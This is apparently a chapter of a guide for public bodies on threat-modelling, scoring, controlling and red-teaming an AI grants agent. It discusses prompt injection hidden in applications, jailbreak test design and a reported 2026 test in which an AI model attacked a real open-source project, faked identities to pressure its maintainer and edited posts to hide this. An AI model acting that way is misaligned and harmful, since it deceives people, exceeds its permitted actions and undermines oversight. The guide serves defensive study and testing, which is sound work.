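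These results are encouraging but weak evidence. The experts saw FRAME's output before rating it and agreed on their ratings together, so they might not have produced the same ranking unaided. The success rates also contain errors, since a language model extracted them from research papers and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so a classifier that reads grant forms will have fewer close matches.

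The experts recommended adding a question about the number of queries an attack needs. Without it, FRAME might overrate attacks that would take hundreds of applications to the grants service.

FRAME rescales feasibility so that the most feasible attack on a system always gets 1, even if the system is well defended. The scores therefore rank the attacks on one system but are a poor way to compare two systems.

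The method for updating scores after a defence is added also overstates the defence's benefit. In a demonstration on the review-ranking model, adversarial training cut the success rate of the top evasion attack to 30%, and Shapira and colleagues multiplied its score of 5.984 by 0.3 to get 1.795. But the old score already included the original success rate. If that rate had been 50%, the correct factor would be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The new score would be 3.59, and the attack would still top the list instead of falling to fourth.

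### CVSS and scores for AI

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual method, give wrong answers. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) gave this known weakness a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum, even when assuming no loss of confidentiality.

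CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case. Because an algorithm can have almost any use, Spring and colleagues had to consider a car crash, and the same score would then apply to a program that sorts holiday photographs. They thought this was probably unreasonable. They also point out that organisations are not supposed to set priorities from the base score alone, although many rely on it heavily.

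A flaw's severity rating can also depend on the version of CVSS used. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) cites a flaw in the login page of a service-desk program that scores 7.3 (High) under CVSS version 3 and 6.9 (Medium) under version 4. A department that promises to fix High flaws within a week would need to specify the version.

Mehra and colleagues also note that CVSS does not measure how much AI helps an attacker. They propose scoring each stage of an attack from 0, if a ready-made AI tool exists, to 3, if the attacker could not even generate the data to train one. The lowest stage score becomes the overall score. The login flaw scores 0, the least effort for an attacker. They have not yet validated the method. It may no longer separate threats well, because general-purpose agents can now help with so many stages that most flaws would probably score 0.

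OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds measures specific to AI. Adversa AI, a security company, described it in late 2024 as a score from 0 to 10 that combines basic, AI-specific and impact measures and adjusts them for factors such as whether a fix exists. According to Starlog, the AI-specific measures include the model's robustness, ethical implications such as bias, and how critical its decisions are. A flaw in a model that diagnoses patients therefore scores higher than one in a model that recommends films. That is an improvement for public bodies. However, the department should keep the separate measures, because good technical scores can make a serious bias problem hard to see in a single total.

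### Expected annual loss

A money estimate avoids the trouble with ranks because pounds can be added and multiplied. The basic formula is

expected annual loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

For hidden instructions in grant applications, suppose there are 200 attempts a year, 15% of them end in a payment and each payment is £8,000. The expected loss is

200 × 0.15 × £8,000 = £240,000

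All three inputs are invented for this example. The 15% matches the sandbox result, but that test involved a different model and no grants officer.

The number of attempts is the least certain input. Each attempt costs £1,200 on average, so if there could be anywhere from 20 to 800 a year, the expected annual loss ranges from £24,000 to £960,000. Even a range this wide can help the decision-maker. A control that stopped every attack and cost £20,000 a year would pay for itself by the 17th attempt, which is below the bottom of the range, so the official can approve it without a better estimate. If the control cost £300,000 a year, it would take 250 attempts to break even, and the decision would depend on whether the department expects more than that.

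The estimate should include the loss in a bad year as well as the average, because the average doesn't show how large the loss could be. If the 200 attempts succeed or fail independently, about 30 will succeed, and the loss will usually be between £160,000 and £320,000. If a gang uses the same wording in all of them, they may all succeed or all fail. The department would then have an 85% chance of losing nothing and a 15% chance of losing £1.6 million. The expected loss is £240,000 in both cases.

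The attacker's gain is often a poor measure of the victim's loss. Microsoft's *DREAD and the PHB* gives the example of a thief who does $2,500 of damage to a car to steal a $50 stereo. In the grants service, each false award also leads to an investigation and may leave an honest firm without the money.

Some harms to citizens have no sensible price, such as having private finances disclosed to a competitor, being wrongly suspected of fraud, or losing an appeal because nobody can explain the decision. Compensation payments measure what the department owes, which may be nothing if the person never finds out. The same sum also matters more to some people than to others. A delay in receiving £8,000 may close a sole trader's business but barely affect a larger firm. The team should list these harms next to the money figure, with the number of people affected and whether the department could put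 things right.

### Choosing a scheme

No single scheme suits every decision:

| Decision | Scheme | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly to fix a reported flaw | Severity table with the department's own entries | New kinds of attack will be missing until someone adds them |
| Which threats on a long list to examine first | Five-point ratings, with likelihood defined per year | One debatable step can change the category |
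| Which attacks on a particular model to test first | FRAME | Little independent evidence, and no ranking of ordinary threats such as stolen logins |
| When to install a patch for ordinary software | CVSS, adjusted for how the department uses the software | The score does not reflect harm to the public |
| Whether a control is worth its cost | Expected annual loss, as a range | Harms without a price drop out |

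DREAD isn't the best choice for any of these. A team that already uses it with good worked examples could continue, but should leave out discoverability and treat high damage as urgent whatever the average score. The OCTAVE relative risk score is still useful for comparing impact across several areas of harm, as long as the team doesn't rely on OCTAVE's matrix.

For the grants service, the team could start with five-point ratings and add a rule that any threat with an impact of 5 goes to a senior official, whatever its total. Hidden instructions score 5 × 5 = 25 and come first. Corrupted labels might score only 2 × 5 = 10, a Medium threat, but the rule still sends them to a senior official. Theft of the classifier's weights might score 1 × 2 = 2 and can wait. The team would then work out an expected loss only for the few threats where the department has to decide whether to spend a lot of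 money.

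## Choosing controls and getting the system approved

The grants team ranked hidden instructions highest, but someone with authority still has to decide what to do about them. That decision needs an owner, a budget and a record. Most governments then require a senior official to approve the whole system before it goes live, although the approval process varies between them.

### Four ways to treat a risk

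- **Avoid:** the department stops doing whatever creates the risk. For example, it could take away the agent's access to other firms' past cases.
- **Reduce:** it adds a control, such as a second login check.
- **Transfer:** it makes someone else bear the cost, through insurance or a contract under which the vendor pays.
- **Accept:** it carries on as before and records who agreed to that.

Most decisions combine several of these. Transferring the risk is the weakest option for a public body. A vendor can repay a lost £8,000, but the department still has to answer to the firm whose accounts it leaked. OCTAVE Allegro also lets a team defer a risk, but deferring it with no deadline amounts to accepting it without anyone's signature.

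Controls also take effort to introduce and can have drawbacks, which a list of threats does not show. The Government Cyber Unit estimates the effort and likely drawbacks of each control for its fictional grants service. A second login check takes several weeks to introduce and annoys users, while requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions takes several months. To stop fraudsters redirecting a grant, the department could build an automatic check that the bank account belongs to the applicant, which takes months. Or it could stop applicants changing their bank details online and have staff check each request, which takes days to set up but may delay genuine changes. A department could reasonably use the manual check while it builds the automatic one.

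### A completed row of the risk register

The Cyber Unit's example register gives a vulnerability and a mitigation for each of its 14 threats, but no owner, cost or residual risk. It shows what someone should do, but not who will do it or what danger will remain afterwards. The grants team's row for hidden instructions fills those gaps (the new figures are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | An applicant hides instructions in a business plan and the agent obeys them |
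| Assets | Other firms' accounts, the case file and grant money |
| Vulnerability | The model cannot reliably tell an applicant's text from the department's instructions |
| Risk before treatment | 5 × 5 = 25, Critical; expected loss of £240,000 a year |
| Decision | Avoid the leak, reduce the false awards, accept the rest |
| Controls | (a) Remove the agent's access to past cases and its power to write to the official file; (b) replace free-form emails with fixed letters; (c) hide the agent's recommendation until an officer has recorded a decision |
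| Owners | Head of grants for the risk; head of IT for building the controls within three months |
| Cost | £30,000 once for all three, plus £50,000 a year in staff time for (c) |
| Residual risk | 5 × 2 = 10, Medium; about two false awards a year, or £16,000 |
| Accepted by | The department's director-general, for 12 months |
| Reopen if | The vendor changes the model, the agent gains a new tool, or staff find more than five false awards |

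The staff cost is 2,000 hours at £25 an hour, assuming officers spend three extra minutes on each of 40,000 applications. The residual loss is based on an assumed 1% of 200 attempts still ending in a payment, because an officer may change a correct decision after seeing the recommendation.

The likelihood rating stays at 5 because 200 independent attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, still give an 87% chance of at least one success. The controls lower the score by reducing the impact, since a successful attacker now gets one undeserved grant but no longer a competitor's accounts.

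Costing the controls separately also helps. Controls (a) and (b) prevent the leak and are cheap. Control (c) saves about £1,120 per attempt, so it needs at least 45 attempts a year to cover its running cost. The team estimated 20 to 800 attempts a year. At the bottom of that range, the control costs more than it saves, and the director-general would have to justify it by the damage that dictated decisions do to public trust.

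A senior official may be comparing this row of the risk register with a leaking roof or a staff shortage. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft revision of US guidance, describes how to feed risk registers into an organisation-wide list of risks. The aim is to express technical risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other kinds of risk, according to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026). Comments on the draft close on December 7, 2026.

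### The American route to authorisation

US agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps. If the grants service were American, its team would work through them like this:

1. **Prepare.** The agency names the people responsible, sets its tolerance for risk and lists the types of information the system holds.
2. **Categorise.** The team rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. A civilian system takes the highest of the three ratings. Leaked finances and corrupted decisions might each rate moderate and a short outage low, so the service as a whole is moderate.
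3. **Select.** The team starts with the moderate baseline, a standard set of controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. It then adds, removes or adjusts controls to suit the system.
4. **Implement.** The team puts the controls in place and describes them in a security plan.
5. **Assess.** Assessors examine documents, interview staff and run tests to find out whether the controls work.
6. **Authorise.** A named official reads the plan, the assessment and the list of unresolved weaknesses, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A yes is the authorisation to operate, which may come with conditions.
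7. **Monitor.** The agency watches for changes that could undermine the decision.

The threat model matters most at the third step, when the team selects controls. Categorisation alone could give the grants service the same baseline controls with or without its agent, because the information at stake is the same. The team needs its list of threats to see which extra controls the agent requires.

#### What MITRE's SAFE-AI adds

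Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) wrote *SAFE-AI* because NIST had not yet adapted its catalogue of security controls to AI, and assessors used to ordinary IT could miss threats specific to AI. They extend the Prepare, Select and Assess steps of NIST's seven-step Risk Management Framework. For the Prepare step, they advise agencies to bring in AI specialists and reconsider how much AI risk they will tolerate.

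The framework divides a system into four elements: its environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. The team has to address each risk in at least one of them, and the guidance for the same control can differ between elements. For instance, access control limits who can change a label in the grants archive and who can copy the classifier's weights. Assessors also get interview questions with sample answers, which should help those who have never examined a model.

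Kressel and colleagues tell the agency to assume that a model that changes after exposure to sensitive information now contains that information, and to protect the model accordingly. The grants classifier would therefore need the same protection as the case archive, including when developers copy the classifier to a less secure test system. This rule settles a question that Allegro left open.

SAFE-AI deliberately leaves out fairness and explainability, so an agency that relies on it still needs to review separately whether its decisions are fair and explainable. Kressel and colleagues also list ignoring a residual risk as one of an organisation's options. A public body would struggle to defend that choice to an auditor, who will ask which official made it.

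#### What the Defense Department's guide adds

The US Department of Defense applies the same framework to its own AI. Version 2 of its tailoring guide (DoD, 2025) maps attacks from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue to controls for each stage of a system's life. Teams choose the controls that are appropriate and feasible, but they may not skip steps or accept unmanageable risks, and their AI systems still need an authorisation. They record every departure from the usual controls in the security plan. If a departure leaves a risk untreated, they track the risk in a "plan of action and milestones" until they have closed it.

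Two other points would be useful in civilian agencies. A model can inherit controls from the infrastructure it runs on, which saves work, but its developers need to see the infrastructure's known vulnerabilities before they rely on it. DoD also recommends that teams examine the system's outputs at least each time they seek re-authorisation, in case the outputs call for a higher category. For example, the grants agent might start with checklists of missing documents and later write summaries of applicants' debts. The guide does not apply retroactively to existing systems, but the department wants its organisations to use it in their annual control reviews.

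#### NIST's overlays are still unfinished

An overlay is a ready-made adjustment to the SP 800-53 baselines for a particular kind of system. NIST is writing overlays for five AI use cases: generative models, predictive models, single agents, multiple agents and AI developers. NIST (2026) issued an outline of the predictive overlay in January for a workshop.

The outline works through 11 example controls. Six of them are not in the moderate baseline, including the one that requires developers to carry out threat modelling, so an agency could implement the whole baseline without anyone modelling the threats to its classifier. The outline also extends least privilege to training pipelines and AI agents, each of which should have its own identity, and advises against deploying a model that misses the organisation's quality targets. One of its two use cases is a model that screens job applicants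 from their CVs and learns from later hiring decisions. The grants classifier is similar, since outsiders write its inputs and past decisions shape its next version.

NIST planned to publish the predictive overlay as a full draft by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on October 20, 2026, and lists no public draft. That update only renamed the project, after an executive order required agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The overlays will be optional, and organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

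Attacks may have changed by the time the overlays are published. The outline links its controls to the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, and in November NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on agents. An agency with a system to approve this year can use the outline's examples and SAFE-AI's control tables, then check later whether the finished overlays add anything.

### The British and European routes

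Secure by Design, the British government's policy for digital services, has ten principles and applies to central departments and their associated public bodies. It replaced a practice in which a security specialist accredited a system, usually near the end of the project. The official responsible for the service now owns its security risks from the start, and the team keeps gathering evidence that the controls work. A British grants service would therefore have no exact equivalent of the American authorisation. This makes it harder to leave security until the end, but it also means there is no single point at which someone must decide whether to approve or refuse the system. The department can create one by requiring a signature on the register before launch.

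In addition to the policy, there is a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. One requires threat modelling that includes attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference. If a developer finds a threat it cannot resolve, it has to tell the organisations that run the system. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Because the code is voluntary, a department cannot enforce it against a vendor, but it can write the standard into a contract.

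In the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must address poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, altered inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The duty falls mainly on the "provider", the organisation that develops the system or has it developed and puts it into service under its own name. A public body that trains its own classifier can therefore be the provider. If it buys the system instead, its main duties are to follow the instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the results.

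The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. A disability benefit would clearly qualify, but a grant for robotics firms probably would not. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments the EU agreed that year move the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The rules will apply for most of the term of a five-year contract signed now, so a public body should include the Article 15 duties in the contract from the start.

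Canadian federal departments must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they automate all or part of an administrative decision. The score places the system at one of four levels according to how it affects people's rights, health and finances, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels. A system with excellent security can still face strict conditions that the American categories would not impose on their own.

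### What to demand from vendors

Salahuddin and colleagues point out that existing rules for supply-chain security had purchased software in mind, not a live model that the customer reaches over the internet. An agency that buys such a service can only check what the contract lets it check. Five terms matter most:

| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Test results | Results for the exact version on sale, with the attacks used, the number of attempts and who ran the tests |
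| Data use | No training on prompts or outputs; a stated storage location and deletion date; the same rules for subcontractors |
| Incident notice | Notice within three working days of discovery, with the relevant logs |
| Model changes | Advance notice of changes to the model or the software around it, and time on the old version while staff test the new one |
| Right to test | Permission to attack the service before launch and after each major change |

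AI companies can be slow to disclose incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists Services Australia's Medicare portal among the outside systems that AI companies' agents reached during training or testing in 2026, and reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Google took about four months to confirm another incident. The article is an opinion piece by a security company executive, who has an interest in the subject. At 160 applications each working day, the grants service would handle about 9,600 applications in 84 days, compared with 480 in three working days.

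The contract's definition of "incident" should also name prompt injection explicitly. According to TechRadar, US guidance from October on incidents during AI training and evaluation treats actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they fall outside its term for a loss of control. A vendor whose contract used that definition might have no duty to report the attack at the top of the grants register.

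An incident notice is of limited use without evidence. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a workshop of more than 400 people, where participants stressed that responders need useful evidence and a clear division of responsibility between vendors and other partners. For a hosted agent, the vendor may hold the only record of the steps the model took, while the department holds the login and file-access logs. The department needs both sets of records to reconstruct an attack.

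Agencies should also plan how they would stop using an AI model, because an agency whose casework depends on one model could not switch to another tool in a month. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) withdrew approval for commercial chatbots, told staff to cancel payments for them and directed employees to its own tool, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security cuts off access to ChatGPT and other commercial AI*.

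A small council may lack the bargaining power to get all five terms. It can buy through a larger body's contract or choose a vendor with better standard terms. If it buys without all five, it should record each refusal (for example, that the vendor does not allow testing) in the register as a residual risk that somebody has to accept.

### Chinese open-weight models

Some buyers face restrictions on where a model comes from. In an order dated July 24, 2026, DHS told federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and remove any they had. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* says agencies can request exceptions, for example where removal would affect a critical function, but must describe how they would reduce the risk. The order also covers third-party products built with DeepSeek. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates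 New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) says affected contractors must look for such products, including those from subcontractors, and report any they find within three business days.

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported on their investigation into how American companies use open-weight models from China. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the Republican chairmen want to bar Chinese-developed models from government systems and federal contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, adds that their 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials" (a list of the models inside a product) and systematic evaluation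 of Chinese models.

The chairmen's best argument is that Chinese AI models would be hard to replace later. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in American phone networks. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, a food delivery company, estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model. Models are also harder to trace than radio masts because developers can adapt and rename them. The maker of Cursor, an American coding tool, built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, so an agency that bought the tool could have acquired a Chinese model without knowing.

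The security argument is less settled. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", because its warning that ordinary evaluations may miss some dangers could apply to any AI system. DoorDash's precautions reassured him. The company treats its models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and accepts only secure file formats. The fear that data will flow to China applies mainly to services hosted there, and the committees themselves accept that running a model on American servers substantially reduces that risk. However, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, and several of them wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. Those findings matter a great deal for an agent that reads strangers'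 documents.

Some writers oppose a blanket ban on Chinese models. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, whatever their origin. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the question of how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to one running entirely on local servers. It also describes how Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the intrusion from OpenAI's test, because hosted models had blocked the work. The article's author is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, though he accepts that the government may decline to buy particular products.

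So the two sides are closer on government use than on private use. An agency can reasonably refuse Chinese models for sensitive work, particularly if domestic ones perform as well, and the cost of replacing a model later is a fair reason to decide early. But banning models by origin does not check whether a particular model is safe. An attacker can poison an American model too, and a modified copy of a Chinese model may have an American name. The bill of materials and the evaluations would be useful whether or not Congress adopts the ban, and an agency outside the United States could ask for both now.

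### Gaps in the frameworks

A department can follow a respected framework and still leave important risks without an owner. In July 2026 Salahuddin and colleagues assessed how well five frameworks cover ten causes of failure in public bodies. The five were NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and AI Risk Management Framework, the international standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001, and COBIT, which deals with IT governance. The team rated coverage as full in six of the 50 pairings of framework and cause, partial in 23 and absent in 21.

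All five frameworks were rated "none" on staff use of unregistered AI tools. No framework required a way to detect such use or a register of approved tools. The other main gap was accountability for that use. The paper's text calls it unaddressed, but its table rates it "partial" for all five because every framework covers accountability in general terms.

The researchers judged these ratings from reading the frameworks and collected no data on how agencies apply them. They acknowledge that practitioners may achieve better coverage with supplementary guidance. At least one rating looks doubtful. The paper gives NIST's AI framework full marks for explaining decisions because of its "Explain function", but the paper itself lists only four functions for that framework, which are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The finding on unregistered tools is more convincing because all five frameworks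 share the gap. The grants department can easily close this gap by adding a row to its register and naming an owner.

### What auditors have found

A 2021 GAO audit of federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers gives some direct evidence that unregistered use goes unassessed. Fourteen agencies had used facial recognition systems belonging to other organisations, such as states or companies, and 13 of the 14 did not know which systems their employees were using. Officials at one agency told the auditors that their staff did not use any such systems, then polled the staff and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches.

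When agencies do assess AI, they often do not measure the level of each risk, so they cannot rank the risks. In December 2024 GAO reviewed federal agencies' first AI risk assessments for critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water. All of the assessments identified uses of AI, but none fully measured the level of risk by combining how harmful an event would be with how likely it was. The agencies therefore could not fully match their mitigations to the risks. GAO traced part of the problem to incomplete guidance from DHS and recommended that DHS improve it. The assessments were first attempts, and because they covered whole sectors, they do not show how well an agency assesses one of its own systems.

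The UK's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that independent assessors had examined 58 critical government IT systems, though not specifically AI systems, and found significant gaps in their cyber resilience. Departments also had at least 228 ageing systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable those were to attack. A grants service that connects a new agent to one of these older systems inherits that system's weaknesses, even if the team has carefully completed the row for hidden instructions.

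## Testing the analysis and keeping it current

The grants department's director-general accepted the risk of hidden instructions, assuming that 1% of attempts would still end in a payment. Nobody has measured that figure, and the threat list behind it is probably incomplete. The last of the four basic questions, "did we do it well?", applies to both the controls and the analysis.

### Checking the threat model

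The team starts by writing a test next to every threat it ranked high. For the grants service, the list might begin like this:

| Claim in the risk register | Test | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot open past cases | Request one using the agent's account | A few |
| The agent can send only fixed letters | Ask the email tool to send free text | A few |
| Officers decide before they see the recommendation | Open an undecided case as an officer and look for it | A few |
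| Every label change leaves a record | Change a label in a copy of the archive, then find the entry | A few |
| Only 1% of attempts with hidden instructions end in a payment | Submit many false applications to a copy of the service | Hundreds |

The first four claims concern ordinary software, which normally does the same thing every time, so a few attempts are enough to test each one. The last needs more attempts because it depends on a language model and a busy officer, whose behaviour varies. If a high-ranked threat has no test, the team should record that its rating is a guess.

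If a second team searches for threats separately, the overlap between the two lists gives a rough idea of how many threats both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 threats, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's threats. If it also found half of all the threats, the total is about 30 (20 × 15 / 10). The teams have listed 25 between them, so about five are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. It would help to include someone with different training on the second team, such as a grants officer or a data scientist.

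The team can also check whether its own list has an entry covering each recent case in a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS or the AI Incident Database. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for US intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents into intentional ones, such as poisoning, and unintentional ones, such as user error, discrimination and data drift. A list that started from attacker profiles will probably include too few unintentional incidents.

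News reports can also reveal gaps in the analysis. During tests in 2026, AI companies' agents reached outside systems including US State Department forms, according to TechRadar, and one Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia. The grants team profiled six kinds of attacker, all with a motive, but its analysis has no entry for another organisation's AI agent that fills in the public application form while pursuing an unrelated task.

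### Red-teaming a deployed system

In red-teaming, people play the part of attackers against a system or a close copy of it. A red-team exercise on the grants service could have seven steps:

1. **Scope.** The head of grants lists the systems that the testers may attack and those they may not, such as live payments. The head also defines success, for example "an officer approves a false application".
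2. **Attacker.** The testers take a profile, such as the gang, and limit themselves to its knowledge and access. In a separate round they also get the standing instructions and the design of the controls, to show the worst case.
3. **Set-up.** The IT team builds a copy of the service with invented applicants and the same model version, tools and permissions.
4. **Attack.** The testers try published attacks, then design new ones to defeat these particular controls.
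5. **Record.** They save every input, output and requested action, and the hours they spent.
6. **Repair.** The developers fix what they can, and the testers attack the changed system.
7. **Report.** The testers describe what worked, what they did not try and how much effort each success took.

The red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, follows a similar cycle. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a chatbot that refused a dangerous request until the testers' software sent it thousands of prompts. The team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It passes its findings to the developers, who try to fix the problems and report back.

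Getting the grants agent to recommend a false application is much easier than getting an officer to approve it, so a report should count these two kinds of success separately. Measuring approvals requires some officers to assess test applications without knowing which are false. The department should tell staff beforehand that it runs such exercises.

### Reading a red team's numbers

Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures is

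(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So even if all 300 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. After n attempts with no successes, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

That result would be just enough to support the 1% in the grants register. Even at that rate, a gang that made 200 attempts would probably succeed at least once. To bring the gang's chance down to 10%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.05%, and showing that would take about 5,700 failed attempts in a row. Testers can't make that many attempts by hand, which is another reason to limit what a successful attack can do.

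If three of the 300 attempts succeed, the best estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. The 300 attempts might be 30 ideas, each reworded ten times. If versions of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect only 30 independent results, and the upper limit after a perfect score rises to 9.5%.

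The limit also applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried, because their attempts were not a random sample of everything a gang might invent next year. For example, 300 failed attempts with white text do not show whether instructions hidden in a scanned image would also fail. A single success is easier to interpret because it proves that the weakness exists.

Results from different testers are also hard to compare. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that governments' testing institutes use different methods, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the differences between the British and American methods.

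### SAIF, a framework for public-sector generative AI

Few sets of test questions exist for generative AI in public services. Lee, Kim and Whang (2025), in *SAIF*, propose writing them in four stages. The tester picks a specific risk, designs a scenario, adds a jailbreak method and chooses a style of prompt. For a welfare chatbot, the risk might be false information and the scenario a question about eligibility. The tester could disguise the request as a hypothetical case and tell the chatbot to play a role. People then rate each answer on a scale for how far it shows the risk.

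The risks fall into four groups: system and operational misuse, unsafe content, harm to society, and legal and rights-related harm. The framework gives 37 examples of specific risks and describes three jailbreak methods and six prompt styles. Testing each risk in just one scenario with every combination of method and style would take 666 prompts. Rating the answers at two minutes each would take about 22 hours, which is manageable for most departments.

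Lee and colleagues report no results from running SAIF on any model, so it is unknown whether its prompts find faults that other tests miss. The framework is a useful checklist for a public chatbot because it covers discrimination and wrong advice, which security tests often leave out. It suits the grants agent less well because its jailbreak methods cover only attacks by the person typing the request, not indirect prompt injection.

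### The July 2026 test that reached real people

Testing an AI agent can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, an agent took actions outside the task against real people or organisations.

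In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

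AISI identified several causes. Errors in some task descriptions made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules, although the agent also misbehaved in runs without those errors. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5. They also occurred in one of 35 runs with an OpenAI model. The other five models had none in a total of 44 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 6.6%. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

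Both organisations published further analysis on October 23. AISI replayed the situation and repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks, and that the model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% comes from replays that began at one point in the run, late enough that an attack was likely, so it is not comparable with the nine runs in 43.

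Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once, but it did not regard the underlying failures as specific to hacking tests. AISI (2026) draws the lesson that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had different causes, but Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that they all lacked monitoring: "You just don’t test without monitoring."

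### What a test plan needs

A red-team exercise on a grants service is much less dangerous than a hacking test with the filters off. But a test email could still reach a real firm, and a fake application could end up in the archive and then in the training data for next year's classifier.

In November 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers higher-risk tests of agents' hacking skills. It advises organisations to threat-model the test itself, use credentials that expire quickly and practise the emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which is consistent with what happened with Mythos 5.

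For the grants service, isolation would mean that:

- the copy contains only invented applicants and has no connection to the live archive or payments
- the network allows connections only to listed addresses, such as the vendor's model
- the email tool delivers everything to a dummy mailbox
- the test accounts stop working when the exercise ends.

A named official must authorise the test by signing off its scope, its dates and the conditions for stopping it. The department also needs written permission from the vendor and anyone else whose systems the testers might touch. Someone not taking part should watch the test live and have the power to stop it.

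AISI paused its riskiest tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs its tests.

### When to reopen the analysis

The acceptance of the grants agent's residual risk expires after 12 months, but some events should reopen the analysis sooner:

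| Event | Grants example | Where to start again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor replaces the language model | Repeat the red-team tests |
| New tool | The agent can now search the company register | Apply STRIDE to the tool and its data flows |
| New data source | The classifier starts to use bank records | Redraw the diagram and its trust boundaries |
| New user group | Applicants can now chat with the agent | Revise the attacker profiles |
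| Published attack | Researchers defeat a filter that the department uses | Try the attack on the test copy and rescore the threat |
| Shift in inputs | Far more applications than usual get high fraud scores | Investigate a sample and recheck the classifier's accuracy |

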